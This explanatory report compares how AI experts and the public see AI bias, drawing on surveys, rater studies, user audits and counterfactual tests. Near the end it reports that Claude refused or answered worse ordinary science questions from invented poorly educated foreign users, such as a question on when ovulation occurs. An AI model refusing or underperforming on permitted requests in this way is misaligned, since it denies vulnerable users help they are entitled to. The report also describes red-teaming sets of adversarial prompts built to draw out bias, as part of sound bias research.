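Female experts were also much more worried than male experts about biased decisions. The tie between experts and the public at 55% therefore partly reflects who works in AI and who answered the email, since 74% of the experts who replied were men and 21% were women. With equal numbers of men and women, the expert figure would have been higher than the public's.

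In the public sample, men and women differed little on most of the specific concerns, but another US study suggests a larger difference. The Washington Times (2025) reported on a national study by researchers at Georgetown University, Boston University and the University of Vermont, in which women were more sceptical of AI than men, especially about ethics, fairness and transparency. The study focused on AI in workplace decisions such as hiring and performance reviews, where women may have more reason to expect unfair treatment than they do from AI in general.

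Black adults were more likely than White adults to say that designers consider Black people's views badly (46% against 37%). But Hispanic adults were more likely than White adults to say that designers consider Hispanic people's views well (23% against 15%), and Asian adults were more likely than White adults to say the same about Asian people's views (35% against 23%). Most of the Asian respondents were English speakers, so their answers may not represent Asian Americans who speak little English.

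### The missing experts

Pew weighted the public's answers to match the US population. It had no reliable figures for the population of AI experts, so it gave each expert's answer equal weight. The expert sample's margin of error, 3.1 points, accounts only for chance, not for possible differences between experts who replied and those who didn't.

Half the experts were Asian, 32% were White, 5% (about 50 people) were Hispanic and 2% (about 20) were Black. The last two groups were too small for separate results. Even a random sample of 20 people would have a margin of error of about 22 points. Black adults in the public sample were more critical than other adults of how designers treat Black people, but we don't know whether the same is true of Black experts. Two fifths of the experts were students, so we learn more about people entering the field than about people who run it.

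To partly make up for this, the researchers interviewed 30 of the experts, with roughly equal numbers from each of the four ethnic groups. The interviews can't show how common a view is, but in them experts brought up attributes that the survey had left out. One Black expert listed people with disabilities among the groups under-represented in AI development. An Asian expert wanted more people from different places. Another Black expert had asked an AI program for pictures of a Black family sitting around a table, and everyone in the pictures looked biracial. An auditor who checked only whether the program could produce pictures of Black people would have missed this.

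McClain and colleagues say they limited their survey to race, ethnicity and gender because prominent cases of AI bias involve these traits and because they had little space. The survey does not measure whether Americans expect AI to fail people because of their age, disability or accent.

### Who expects personal harm

In the same survey, 43% of the public and 15% of the experts thought AI was more likely to harm than benefit them personally. Among those who gave an opinion, the figures were 64% and 16%, so leaving out people who were unsure widens the gap from 28 points to 48.

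The answers by ethnic group don't fit the idea that this difference reflects who expects to suffer from AI bias. Black adults were somewhat less likely than White adults to expect AI to harm them personally (39% against 45%), even though the public thought that designers take Black people into account much less well than White people. The figure was 41% for Hispanic adults and 27% for Asian adults. People who expected harm may have been thinking of their jobs, their privacy or false information.

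Most female experts thought that designers neglect women, but 64% expected AI to benefit them personally and only 23% expected it to harm them. These answers need not conflict, since a woman who works in AI can reasonably expect to gain from its growth and still think that it will serve women worse than men.

### Why practitioners chose fairness more often but rated it lower

Jakesch and colleagues published their survey of ethical values in June 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. It describes attitudes to earlier AI software that predicts who will repay a loan or enjoy a film. Its main result still matters because it shows how one group can seem both more and less committed to fairness than another.

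After the researchers dropped everyone who failed more than one attention check, 516 of the 743 people in the census-matched US sample remained, along with 607 of the 755 crowdworkers and 140 of the 175 AI practitioners. When participants picked the five most important of twelve values, practitioners chose fairness more often than the census-matched sample did. But when participants rated individual values for a particular AI system, practitioners rated most of them, including fairness, lower.

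Rating values and picking the top five measure different things, because a person who rates all twelve values as extremely important can still pick only five. In the census-matched sample, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. Many people picked all four, which left them only one more choice. Practitioners spread their choices more widely, picking safety and performance less often and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often.

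The ratings fit this explanation. The next table uses the researchers' statistical model to compare a white man in the census-matched sample with an otherwise similar practitioner, both judging a bank's loan-screening system. Higher scores mean greater importance.

| Value | Census-matched sample | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Privacy | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Accountability | 0.82 | 0.72 |
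| Fairness | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Safety | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Transparency | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Autonomy | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Practitioners rate fairness lower than the public does, but the gap is wider for privacy and accountability, so fairness ranks second among practitioners and fourth among the public. Some of the scores are too close for the exact order to mean much, but they show how practitioners could rate fairness lower than the public does and still rank it higher. The tasks also differed in that participants picked from twelve values for AI in general, whereas the ratings covered only seven values for a particular system.

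Jakesch and colleagues told participants that making a system treat all people equally might make its predictions less accurate, and asked whether its developers should put fairness or performance first. The census-matched sample divided almost evenly, while practitioners leaned more towards fairness. But once the researchers adjusted for participants' backgrounds, including their politics, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The survey is therefore weak evidence that working in AI makes people more willing to give up accuracy for fairness.

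The paper gives conflicting results for the crowdworkers. According to the text, they were less likely than the census-matched sample to put performance first, but in the adjusted model they favoured performance significantly more. One of the two may be an error, or the adjustment may have reversed the result. Either way, the discrepancy is a reason for caution about using crowdworkers to represent the public on this question.

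Another difficulty is that the definition of fairness participants read had two parts that can conflict. It said that a fair system treats all people equally and works equally well for everyone regardless of race, gender, sexual orientation and ability. A diagnostic program that applies the same threshold to everyone treats people equally but may miss more disease in one group than another. The question about fairness and performance mentioned only equal treatment. Someone who chose performance for a clinic's disease predictor may have wanted it to work well for every patient, which the definition also counts as fairness.

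All three samples preferred privacy to fairness when the two conflicted. The questionnaire explained that fairness might require developers to collect more sensitive data, and most respondents still put privacy first. A bank, for example, needs to know which applicants are Black to find out whether its program rejects more of them than equally reliable white applicants. Practitioners and the public may both approve of fairness in principle but object to the data collection that would reveal unfairness.

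### Seventy-one predictions about AI

For the third survey, *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts directly how likely unequal treatment is. The study appeared in *AI & Society* in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*, but the preprint is from 2024, so the answers are from that year or earlier.

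A survey company recruited the public sample to match the German population in age, gender, socio-economic status and region. The researchers found the experts through their own contacts, through email addresses in journals and conference papers, and by asking recipients to pass the survey on. Of the 119 experts, 93 were men, 77 lived in Germany, and half had no more than five years' experience in AI. Eleven described their knowledge of the field as basic.

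Participants read short predictions about AI in ten years' time, such as "creates many jobs" or "divides society". They rated how likely each one was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. The paper prints the scores with percentage signs, but a likelihood score of 13 means that the average answer was slightly on the "likely" side, not that 13% of people expected something to happen.

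On average, the experts rated the 71 predictions as more likely (25 vs. 13), less risky (19 vs. 35) and more useful (15 vs. −5) than the public did. Their overall judgement was close to neutral at −4, compared with −20 for the public.

Brauner and colleagues then estimated how much risk and benefit each contributed to a person's overall judgement of AI. With all scores on a scale from −1 to +1, they found approximately:

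- Experts: overall judgement = −0.10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit
- Public: overall judgement = −0.04 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

Perceived benefit counted for more than perceived risk in both groups' judgements, about three times as much among experts and twice as much among the public. If perceived risk rises by 0.5, the experts' judgement falls by about 0.10 and the public's by about 0.18. Perceived benefit would have to rise by about 0.16 for the experts and 0.26 for the public to offset this. So experts and the public could agree about the risks and benefits of an AI system and still disagree about whether to welcome it.

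These weights come from comparing people with one another, so they don't show that any individual does this calculation mentally. In the public sample, people who thought AI was risky also tended strongly to think it was useless, which makes it harder to separate the effects of perceived risk and perceived usefulness. The experts were more likely, and perhaps better able, to see AI as both risky and useful.

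### Experts expected AI to prefer some groups

One of the 71 predictions was that AI "prefers certain groups of people". The experts were more pessimistic than the public about this one, which reverses the general pattern. The table shows it with four related predictions, with the experts' score first in each pair.

| In ten years, AI ... | Likelihood (experts / public) | Personal risk (experts / public) | Good or bad overall (experts / public) |
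|---|---|---|---|
| prefers certain groups of people | 66.7 / 13.0 | 62.3 / 38.2 | −59.4 / −32.5 |
| divides society | 43.8 / 42.4 | 58.3 / 46.7 | −78.1 / −40.1 |
| decides on hiring, promotions and dismissals | 55.2 / 24.5 | 56.3 / 58.0 | −21.8 / −45.5 |
| decides who gets an important loan | 68.1 / 35.7 | 29.0 / 42.1 | −17.4 / −32.9 |
| increases social justice | −12.5 / −38.8 | 18.8 / 28.3 | 14.6 / −8.6 |

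Experts thought it much more likely than the public did that AI would prefer certain groups. The gap of nearly 54 points was the third largest in the survey. The two larger gaps were for AI becoming humorous, which experts thought more likely than the public did, and AI destroying humanity, which experts thought more unlikely. Experts also had a more negative view of AI preferring certain groups. In overall judgement, it ranked seventh worst of the 71 predictions among experts and 25th worst among the public.

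This result helps explain how experts and the public can be equally concerned about bias but have different expectations of it. In the US survey, the two groups were equally concerned, but nobody asked how likely they thought bias was. The German experts and public differed a great deal on likelihood and less on personal risk. The two surveys' results are compatible, but they can't simply be combined because the surveys took place in different countries and used different wording.

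The experts' scores are imprecise because each participant rated only 15 of the 71 predictions, so about 25 experts and 230 members of the public rated each one. Judging by the spread of answers across the whole survey, the margin of error for likelihood scores is about ±26 points for experts and ±9 for the public. A 54-point gap is probably too large to be due to chance, even though it was singled out from 71 predictions. The 10-point difference in how risky the two groups thought it would be for AI to increase social justice is well within the margin of error.

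The wording is a more serious problem. "Prefers certain groups of people" could describe a face-recognition program that works best on pale skin, or a machine that likes some people more than others. AI experts would probably think of the first, because they know the research on biased data. Lay people could easily think of the second and find it far-fetched. The experts also answered in English and the public in German, which may have added to the difference. Interviews would help to settle the matter. Brauner and colleagues describe a study in which Jensen and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 AI experts and 25 members of the public in the United States. Both groups said that AI reflects its creators and their biases, and both worried that it could worsen inequality. The low score in the German survey therefore may not mean that lay people are unaware that AI can be biased.

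The prediction also doesn't specify which groups AI would prefer, so people with opposite fears could give the same answer. The US question about bias has the same problem.

Brauner and colleagues also asked participants to rate the risk of each prediction for society as a whole. Among both experts and the public, these ratings followed the ratings of personal risk so closely that the researchers left them out of the analysis. It may still matter whether a survey asks about groups or about the respondent, as the African study's wording suggests. Most of the 71 predictions, such as the one about criminals misusing AI, threaten nearly everyone, so people have less reason to separate themselves from society than when they consider a tool that fails people who cannot read. The two sets of ratings could also rise and fall together even if people consistently thought society was more at risk than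 themselves.

Neither the experts nor the public expected AI to increase social justice, and the public expected it less than the experts did. On average, the public judged the prospect slightly negatively. Most Germans probably don't oppose social justice, so they may have disliked the idea of AI being in charge of it. They also gave low scores to predictions that AI would make political decisions or administer justice.

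Bias in hiring and lending can deprive people of work or money, and the experts saw a bigger difference between these two uses of AI than the public did. They rated AI decisions on hiring, promotions and dismissals as much riskier than AI decisions on loans (56 against 29), while the public considered both risky (58 and 42). The US experts made a similar distinction when McClain and colleagues asked whether AI would do better or worse than people who make such decisions for a living. On loans, 41% of the experts thought AI would do better and 31% thought it would do worse. On hiring, only 19% thought it would do better and 55% worse. The US public was sceptical about both, with 39% expecting AI to do worse on loans and 51% on hiring. Neither survey asked for reasons, so the experts may have been thinking of accuracy, of bias, or of how much easier it is to check whether someone repaid a loan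 than whether a rejected applicant would have been good at the job.

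## What experts and lay people notice when they inspect AI output

When a survey asks about AI in general, people may imagine different systems. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by showing experts and lay people the same AI output and asking whether it is biased. When Pfohl and colleagues did this with medical answers, lay raters reported more bias than either of two expert groups. The Nteasee survey found the opposite.

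Pfohl and colleagues published their study in *Nature Medicine* in September 2024. They tested Google's Med-PaLM 2, a model from 2023, so the rates of bias they found are out of date. The differences between the raters will stay relevant longer. Google funded the study and employed most of its authors, several of whom, including Asiedu and Dieng, also worked on the African study.

### Six forms of bias

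The researchers first had to decide what would count as bias. They consulted nine US specialists in fields such as health, housing, law and AI ethics, tried out draft instructions on five physicians, and read answers in which Med-PaLM 2 had failed. They settled on six forms of bias:

- inaccuracy for some groups, such as telling young people that they are not at risk of joint disease
- leaving out some groups' experiences, such as discussing incontinence only in women who have given birth
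- stereotypical language
- failure to mention causes outside people's control, such as poor access to diagnosis
- failure to challenge a prejudiced assumption in the question
- withholding information or resources, such as giving one group worse advice about malaria than another

One of the paper's examples is an answer that correctly states that doctors diagnose cancer later in a certain group but does not explain why. A physician checking the facts could pass this answer, while a specialist in health inequality could fail it. Both would have noticed the same thing but disagreed about whether to call it bias.

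### The questions and the raters

Ordinary health questions seldom provoke biased answers, so the researchers assembled EquityMedQA, seven sets of questions designed to do so.

| Set | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended Medical Adversarial Queries | 182 | Provocative requests, many with a false or offensive assumption |
| Equity in Health AI | 300 | Well-meant questions about topics with known health gaps in the US |
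| Failure-Based Red Teaming, manual | 150 | Questions that people wrote to target known failures of Med-PaLM 2 |
| Failure-Based Red Teaming, LLM | 3,558 (661 rated) | Variations that Med-PaLM 2 generated from earlier questions |
| Tropical and Infectious Diseases | 106 | Questions about tropical diseases in particular places |
| Counterfactual Context, manual | 123 pairs | Pairs that people wrote, differing in a detail such as race or location |
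| Counterfactual Context, LLM | 200 pairs | Similar pairs that Med-PaLM 2 generated |

The comparison set had 1,061 ordinary questions of the kind people type into a search engine. A mixed set of 240 combined 140 ordinary questions with 100 from the provocative set in the first row.

The raters were 11 physicians, 9 health equity experts and 262 members of the US public, whom the researchers call consumers. Five of the health equity experts also had medical training. Qualtrics and its partners recruited the consumers to match the US population in age and race.

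The raters produced 17,099 ratings in total, but some rated far more than others. Each consumer rated three answers, all from the mixed set. The busiest physician rated 3,006 items and the busiest health equity expert 2,783, so these two people account for about a third of all the ratings. The results for physicians and health equity experts therefore depend heavily on how a few individuals rate.

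The experts also worked faster, typically spending a little over a minute on each item, whereas the typical consumer spent 13 minutes on three answers. Consumers may have needed the time to get used to the task, but they may also have read more closely than someone working through hundreds of answers.

### Physicians and health equity experts

On the mixed set, physicians reported bias in 7.8% of their ratings and health equity experts in 22.0%. Across the EquityMedQA sets, the rates were close, at 14.1% for physicians and 12.6% for health equity experts.

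Physicians and health equity experts agree less than the second result suggests, because their differences largely cancel out in the average. Physicians reported more bias than health equity experts in answers to the AI-generated variations, which made up more than 40% of the EquityMedQA answers. Health equity experts more often found inaccuracy or missing perspectives in answers to the well-meant questions about US health gaps.

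Oddly, health equity experts reported more bias on the mixed set, where most questions were ordinary, than on sets designed to provoke bias. They reported bias in only 3.0% of answers to the 1,061 ordinary questions. The provocative questions in the mixed set were unusually offensive, which may partly explain the difference. Different experts may also have done most of the rating on different sets.

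In a second task, raters saw two answers to the same question and chose the more biased one or called a tie. The researchers compared Med-PaLM 2 with its predecessor, Med-PaLM, on the ordinary questions. Physicians called a tie about 96% of the time and health equity experts about 79%. When the experts saw a difference, they usually considered Med-PaLM 2 less biased. Both groups favoured Med-PaLM 2 even more often when the other answer came from a human physician.

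The third task used the paired questions, one of which asked how to reduce the risk of breast cancer, first for a white woman and then for a Black man. Raters judged whether the ideal answers would differ, whether the actual answers did, and whether the two answers together were biased. On the pairs that people wrote, physicians reported bias in 12.7% of ratings and health equity experts in 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

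Over both sets of pairs, though, health equity experts were more likely to say that the ideal answers should differ. Any judgement of the AI depends on this question, because identical answers are right if two patients need the same advice but fail one of them if they don't.

### Consumers reported the most bias

The next table covers the 238 questions in the mixed set that have ratings from all three groups. The first two rows count each rating separately, and the last row combines the ratings of each answer by majority vote.

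| | Physicians | Health equity experts | Consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings that reported any bias | 8% | 22% | 43% |
| Ratings that reported significant bias | 2.5% | 6.4% | 19.6% |
| Answers biased by majority vote | 4 (1.7%) | 19 (8.0%) | 50 (21.0%) |

Consumers were nearly twice as likely as health equity experts to report bias, and more than five times as likely as physicians. They were also more likely to call the bias significant.

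The gap between the youngest and oldest consumers, however, was larger than the gap between consumers and health equity experts. Consumers aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings. The figure fell steadily with age, to 22% among those aged 65 and over, the same rate as the health equity experts. The gap between consumers and health equity experts therefore depends on the ages of the people Qualtrics recruited. Even the oldest consumers and the health equity experts reported more bias than the physicians. The age groups differed most on missing structural explanations, stereotypes and lack of inclusiveness.

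Black consumers reported bias in 59% of their ratings and white consumers in 37%. After the researchers adjusted for age and gender, the odds that a Black consumer would report bias were about 1.8 times those for a white consumer. Other differences by race were not statistically significant, and men and women gave similar ratings. The sample included only 33 Black consumers, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

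### How the voting rule changes the result

When several people rate the same answer, researchers need a rule for combining their ratings. Suppose two panels of three raters each read ten answers, and each panel reports bias nine times in total. In Panel A the reports are scattered across the answers, while in Panel B all three raters object to the same three answers.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
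| Answers that three raters call biased | 1 | 3 |
| Answers that two raters call biased | 1 | 0 |
| Answers that one rater calls biased | 4 | 0 |
| Answers that nobody calls biased | 4 | 7 |
| Share of all ratings that report bias | 9/30 = 30% | 9/30 = 30% |
| Biased if any rater says so | 6/10 = 60% | 3/10 = 30% |
| Biased if a majority says so | 2/10 = 20% | 3/10 = 30% |

Both panels reported bias equally often, but Panel A seems twice as critical as Panel B under the "any rater" rule and less critical under the majority rule. The choice of rule matters more when raters disagree.

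The effect is easy to calculate when three raters report bias independently, each with probability *p*:

- At least one reports bias: 1 − (1 − *p*)³
- At least two report bias: 3*p*² − 2*p*³

If *p* is 8%, as among the physicians, the "any rater" rule would give 22% and the majority rule about 2%. If *p* is 43%, as among the consumers, the "any rater" rule would give 81% and the majority rule 40%.

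The consumers' actual majority figure was only 21%, probably because the published count treats "minor bias" and "significant bias" as separate votes. If one rater chooses "minor", another "significant" and a third "no bias", no option has a majority, even though two of the three saw bias. Applying the majority formula separately to the 23% of ratings for minor bias and the 20% for significant bias gives about 24% in total, close to the published figure. This is a rough check because the number of consumers per answer varied, but it suggests that the share of answers in which most raters saw some bias was considerably higher than 21%.

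### Raters in the same group seldom agreed

Pfohl and colleagues found that raters within each group agreed only slightly more than they would by chance on whether an answer was biased. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.09 among physicians, 0.12 among health equity experts and 0.02 among consumers.

Simple percentages would give a different impression. Two physicians who read the same answer agreed about 86.8% of the time. But physicians nearly always answered "no bias", so they would have agreed about 85.5% of the time even if they had distributed their few reports of bias at random. Alpha compares the improvement over chance with the largest possible improvement:

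(86.8 − 85.5) / (100 − 85.5) = 0.09

The same calculation implies that pairs of health equity experts agreed about 70% of the time (66% expected by chance) and pairs of consumers about 52% (51% expected by chance). Consumers reported a lot of bias but hardly agreed on which answers contained it. A developer could learn from their ratings that many people distrust the model, but would need far more than three raters per answer to find out what to fix.

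Even careful raters can have low agreement. People with different backgrounds may see different problems, and the strong effect of age alone would make a mixed group of consumers disagree. The researchers also point out that the task was complex and that measures such as alpha can be low even when raters usually give the same answer.

### More reports of bias do not mean better detection

The consumers may have found bias that the experts missed, or reported bias where there was none. How often each group reports bias can't show which group is more accurate. Suppose one group calls 8 of 100 answers biased and another calls 43 biased. If 10 answers are really biased, the second group has wrongly flagged at least 33. If 50 are really biased, the first group has missed at least 42.

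Finding out would require an independent record of which answers were biased, which Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge they did not have. They suggest that consumers may have brought a wider range of perspectives, but may also have reported bias as a precaution when they lacked the medical knowledge to judge. The instructions did not ask about other faults, so some raters may have marked an answer as biased only because it was poor.

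A small part of the study did allow a check, because it used nine questions that another team had written to test whether AI models repeat racial myths about medicine. In response to a question about differences between Black and white skin, Med-PaLM 2 generated the claim that Black skin tends to be thicker, which the study's researchers class as a misconception. Only one of five physicians and one of five health equity experts reported bias in this answer.

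The older Med-PaLM had correctly answered that skin colour does not affect its thickness. When the five health equity experts compared the two answers for bias, two preferred the false answer and one preferred the correct one. Most raters also saw no bias in answers that recommended a kidney-function formula with an adjustment for Black patients, even though newer formulas leave race out.

The "any rater" rule would have flagged the answer about skin in both groups, but a majority vote would not have. The rule is therefore useful for finding answers that someone should check against the medical evidence, even though it exaggerates how much bias raters see as a group. Consumers did not rate these nine questions, so we don't know how they would have done. They might well have done worse, because the mistake sounds like an ordinary medical fact.

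### Trained raters and the public on AI images

A newer study suggests that professional raters can miss bias in pictures too. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) compared "policy raters", whom a company had trained in rules about unsafe content, with 637 lay raters from the online platform Prolific. They recruited the lay raters from the United States and Britain, with similar numbers from each of 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity.

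Both groups judged the same 1,000 AI-generated pictures and the prompts that produced them. The pictures came from a contest to find harmless-looking prompts, such as "a group of typical scientists", that lead to harmful images. The researchers sorted 450 pictures under bias, 300 under sexually explicit content and 250 under violence.

Rastogi and colleagues counted a picture as harmful if that was the lay raters' most common verdict. By that standard, policy raters missed a larger share of harmful pictures in the bias category than in the explicit or violent categories. Automated filters also did badly on bias. The policy raters and two such filters unanimously passed 68% of the pictures in the bias category, compared with 38% of the explicit pictures and 35% of the violent ones. Viewers have to know a stereotype already to recognize it in a picture, but they need no such knowledge to recognize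 nudity or blood.

The researchers' choice of pictures exaggerates how much policy raters miss. In the original collection, all five policy raters and the person who submitted the picture had called 44% of the pictures unsafe. The researchers wanted pictures that people disagreed about, so such cases made up only 5.5% of the 1,000 they chose. In another 37% of the 1,000, the submitter had called the picture unsafe and all five policy raters had called it safe. The policy raters would probably have agreed with the public more often on a random selection.

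Using the lay verdict as the standard also assumes that lay people are right when policy raters disagree with them. The researchers had no information on the policy raters' age, gender or ethnicity, so they could not tell whether the disagreement came from the training or from the raters' backgrounds.

The lay raters' backgrounds affected which pictures they flagged. In repeated simulations, the researchers drew five ratings from one ethnic group and five from everybody else. The South Asian, Latino and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 pictures in the bias category that the other raters would probably have passed. White raters would probably have passed 17 that the rest flagged. These are small shares of 450 pictures, but a company that relies on three to five raters could miss them because of whom it happened to recruit. Unlike in the medical study, age had almost no effect on the average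 harm ratings, although the youngest raters flagged more of the pictures in the bias category.

The study also asked raters how harmful a picture was to them and how harmful other people would find it. On a scale from 0 to 4, white raters gave an average of 0.77 for themselves and 1.15 for others, while Black raters gave 1.20 and 1.35. Both groups saw more harm to others, but the gap was much smaller among Black raters. Differences between ethnic groups also narrowed when people judged on others' behalf. So the wording of the question can change how much harm people report in the same picture and how much groups disagree about it.

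### Few lay people noticed skewed training data

The studies described so far tested whether people notice bias in what a system produces. Specialists can also look for bias earlier, in the data the system learns from. In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025) tested whether lay people can do this too, using a prototype that recognises emotions in faces.

In three online experiments with 769 participants, researchers showed people examples of an AI system's training pictures. In the first, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. A system trained on such pictures could learn to treat race as a sign of emotion. In the second, certain racial groups were missing, so some participants saw only white faces. The third included both of these conditions, their opposites, and a balanced set of pictures, and the researchers recruited equal numbers of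 Black and white participants for it.

Participants then judged whether the system treated every racial group equally. Most did not notice bias in any of the three experiments, according to Penn State's news release on the research, *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. In the third experiment, Black participants were more likely than white participants to notice bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

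People did respond to bias in the system's performance. When the system correctly read white people's expressions but misread Black people's, participants considered it biased and paid little attention to the training pictures.

The results could mean that people overlooked the pattern in the pictures, or that they saw it but did not realise it would affect how the system worked. The question about equal treatment doesn't distinguish between the two. The experiments also had no expert group. AI researchers would presumably have understood the danger of training on such pictures, but this is worth testing because the medical experts failed to spot a well-known racial myth.

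### Audits by ordinary users

If lay people recognise bias mainly when they see a system fail, their best chance to find it comes after the system is released. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) named the process in which users notice something suspicious, discuss it with others, form a hypothesis and test it by trying different inputs. The researchers compared how users in several such cases had detected, examined and discussed a system's biases. They think such audits work best when people with varied experiences take part and share what they find.

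*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) claims that audits by small groups of experts often miss serious problems that users detect quickly. One reason, according to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023), is that experts may not know about new ways a system harms marginalised communities. Users also greatly outnumber auditors and try things that auditors wouldn't think of.

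But the well-known cases are themselves a biased sample. They became well known because users found something, and problems that users missed left no public discussion to study. The cases therefore show that users can find problems experts miss, but not how often this happens.

In a more controlled test, described in *End-User Audits*, Lam and colleagues (2022) asked 17 people without technical training to audit Perspective API, a widely used program that scores how toxic online comments are. Auditing it by hand would mean reading thousands of comments, so the researchers built a web tool called IndieLabel. A user rates a small number of comments, and the tool predicts how that user would rate the rest. It then shows topics on which the user's ratings and the program's scores seem to differ. The user examines the examples and writes a report.

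The participants found problems that formal audits had already identified and some that had received little attention. The program gave low toxicity scores to veiled hate that reinforces stigma, and high scores to slurs that marginalised communities have reclaimed. Spotting either mistake requires knowing how a community speaks, which may be why specialists had paid them less attention. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, says nobody had flagged some of the bias problems before.

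The test was small, and the participants had a lot of help. IndieLabel relied on predictions of their opinions, which could be wrong. A disagreement between one user and the program is also not necessarily the program's mistake. The result is evidence that lay people can audit a system with good tools, but it doesn't show that they would do so unaided.

Later work has focused on improving those tools. *MIRAGE* (2025) describes a website that shows pictures from several AI image generators side by side, because users who see only one generator's pictures may miss details that a comparison would make obvious. Its findings are preliminary and come from only five user studies. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), which involved educators in Hawaii, notes that companies still rely on crowdworkers for user audits and may not get the most useful results from them. The researchers want tools designed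 for particular communities and the harms they experience. *MonitrLLM* (2026) collects people's ordinary conversations with language models, along with what they were trying to do and whether they think it worked.

Even good tools leave some kinds of bias hard for users to see. A person refused a loan by a bank's program cannot tell whether it accepted a similar applicant of another race. To find out, applicants would have to pool their results, or someone with access to the bank's records would have to compare its decisions. User audits also depend on people who use the system and have time to complain. People who cannot read a chatbot's answers, or whose language it does not support, are unlikely to take part, even though experts and the public in the African study both ranked literacy as the attribute most likely to matter.

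## Which attributes measured performance depends on

Measurements support some of what experts and the public expect of AI bias, but researchers have measured some attributes far more thoroughly than others. AI systems clearly work less well in some languages and accents, and speech recognition makes more mistakes with Black Americans than with White Americans. Results on race in medical chatbots conflict. Experts and the public in the African study both ranked literacy first, but researchers have mostly tested its effect with invented users. They know almost nothing about the effect of living in the countryside.

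### Changing one detail and comparing the answers

A counterfactual test, such as Pfohl and colleagues' paired questions, gives an AI system the same prompt twice with one attribute changed. One prompt might describe a White man with sudden pain in his side, and the other a Black man with the same pain, pulse and test results. If the system consistently recommends a stronger painkiller for one of them, the changed word must be the cause.

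Researchers can also combine attributes. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care by Chinese large language models* varied the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance in 19 medical cases. Each attribute had two possible values, which made 32 versions of each case. The researchers ran each version 25 times.

The repetition matters because a chatbot can give different answers to an identical prompt. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, call the rate at which this happens the noise floor. They cite a test in which a medical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. If it changed its action in 10% of pairs that differed only in the patient's race, very little of that 10% would be evidence of bias. They also cite a study in which demographic details changed 20.3% of six models'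 answers to medical exam questions. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the answers would have changed with identical prompts.

Tests with many comparisons also produce false positives. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in the larger of their two studies. At the usual 5% threshold, about 69 would look significant even if the patient's identity made no difference, so the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

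### Why a changed label can miss a disparity

Users rarely tell a chatbot their race or education, but their writing can reveal these. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, argue that tests that swap only a name or a label overlook this.

A patient with little schooling might write "my chest feel heavy since morning", while a graduate might write about "a crushing pain that spreads to my left arm". Changing "graduate" to "left school at twelve" in the second message leaves its fluent description intact. This test can show whether the model responds unfairly to the label, but not whether it interprets the first patient's message correctly. Developers also train chatbots to respond carefully to explicit mentions of race, so a label may produce better behaviour than an indirect cue.

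Kearney and colleagues instead began each test with one of 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people, then added a question whose answer should not depend on who was asking. Both models they tested, Llama 3 and Qwen3, often answered differently depending on the ethnicity, sex, age or religion of the person in the conversation. For example, Llama 3's answers to Black and White users differed by a statistically significant amount on just under half of the medical questions.

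This result is weaker than it sounds. For medical and legal advice, the researchers selected the questions on which each model was least certain. Across all questions, the average differences were at most a few percentage points. The users may also have talked about different subjects, which could have influenced the models as much as the users' style did.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of signalling that a user is Black or White: a first name, an explicit statement, a dialect and an earlier conversation. They sent 14.8 million requests for advice on health, pay and law to three models, including GPT-5.2. Names and earlier conversations produced little or no average difference between the answers given to Black and White users, while dialect and explicit statements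 often produced one. GPT-5.2's legal advice was more favourable to Black users with some cues and to White users with others. An auditor who used only one cue could therefore have found bias in either direction or no bias at all.

Like Kearney and colleagues, Tonneau and colleagues used earlier conversations as a cue, but they found much smaller differences between groups. In one of their two sets of conversations, they matched users who had started with the same prompt, so differences in topic may explain part of the larger differences that Kearney and colleagues found.

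### Literacy and education

The most direct test of whether a user's education affects model performance is *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), which put a short self-introduction from an invented user before each multiple-choice question. These users included a neuroscientist from Boston and a man with little schooling from a Russian village. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 science questions that two models answered correctly, averaged over a male and a female version of each user.

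| User | Claude Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 95.6 | 96.2 |
| American, highly educated | 95.1 | 95.9 |
| American, little education | 92.0 | 93.9 |
| Chinese, highly educated | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| Chinese, little education | 83.8 | 94.0 |
| Iranian, highly educated | 92.1 | 96.3 |
| Iranian, little education | 80.0 | 93.4 |

Claude did much worse for users who were both foreign and poorly educated, while GPT-4 scored only two or three points lower for any poorly educated user. Part of Claude's drop came from refusals, which counted as incorrect answers. Across the experiments, it refused nearly 11% of questions from poorly educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when no user description was given. It refused to tell one such user when ovulation usually occurs but answered the same question for others.

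The researchers acknowledge that the descriptions were caricatures, and a strange description can confuse a model for reasons unrelated to education. In another comparison, Llama 3 answered 67% of the science questions correctly for a well-educated American and 74% for a less educated one, but 89% with no description. The models are also several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots.

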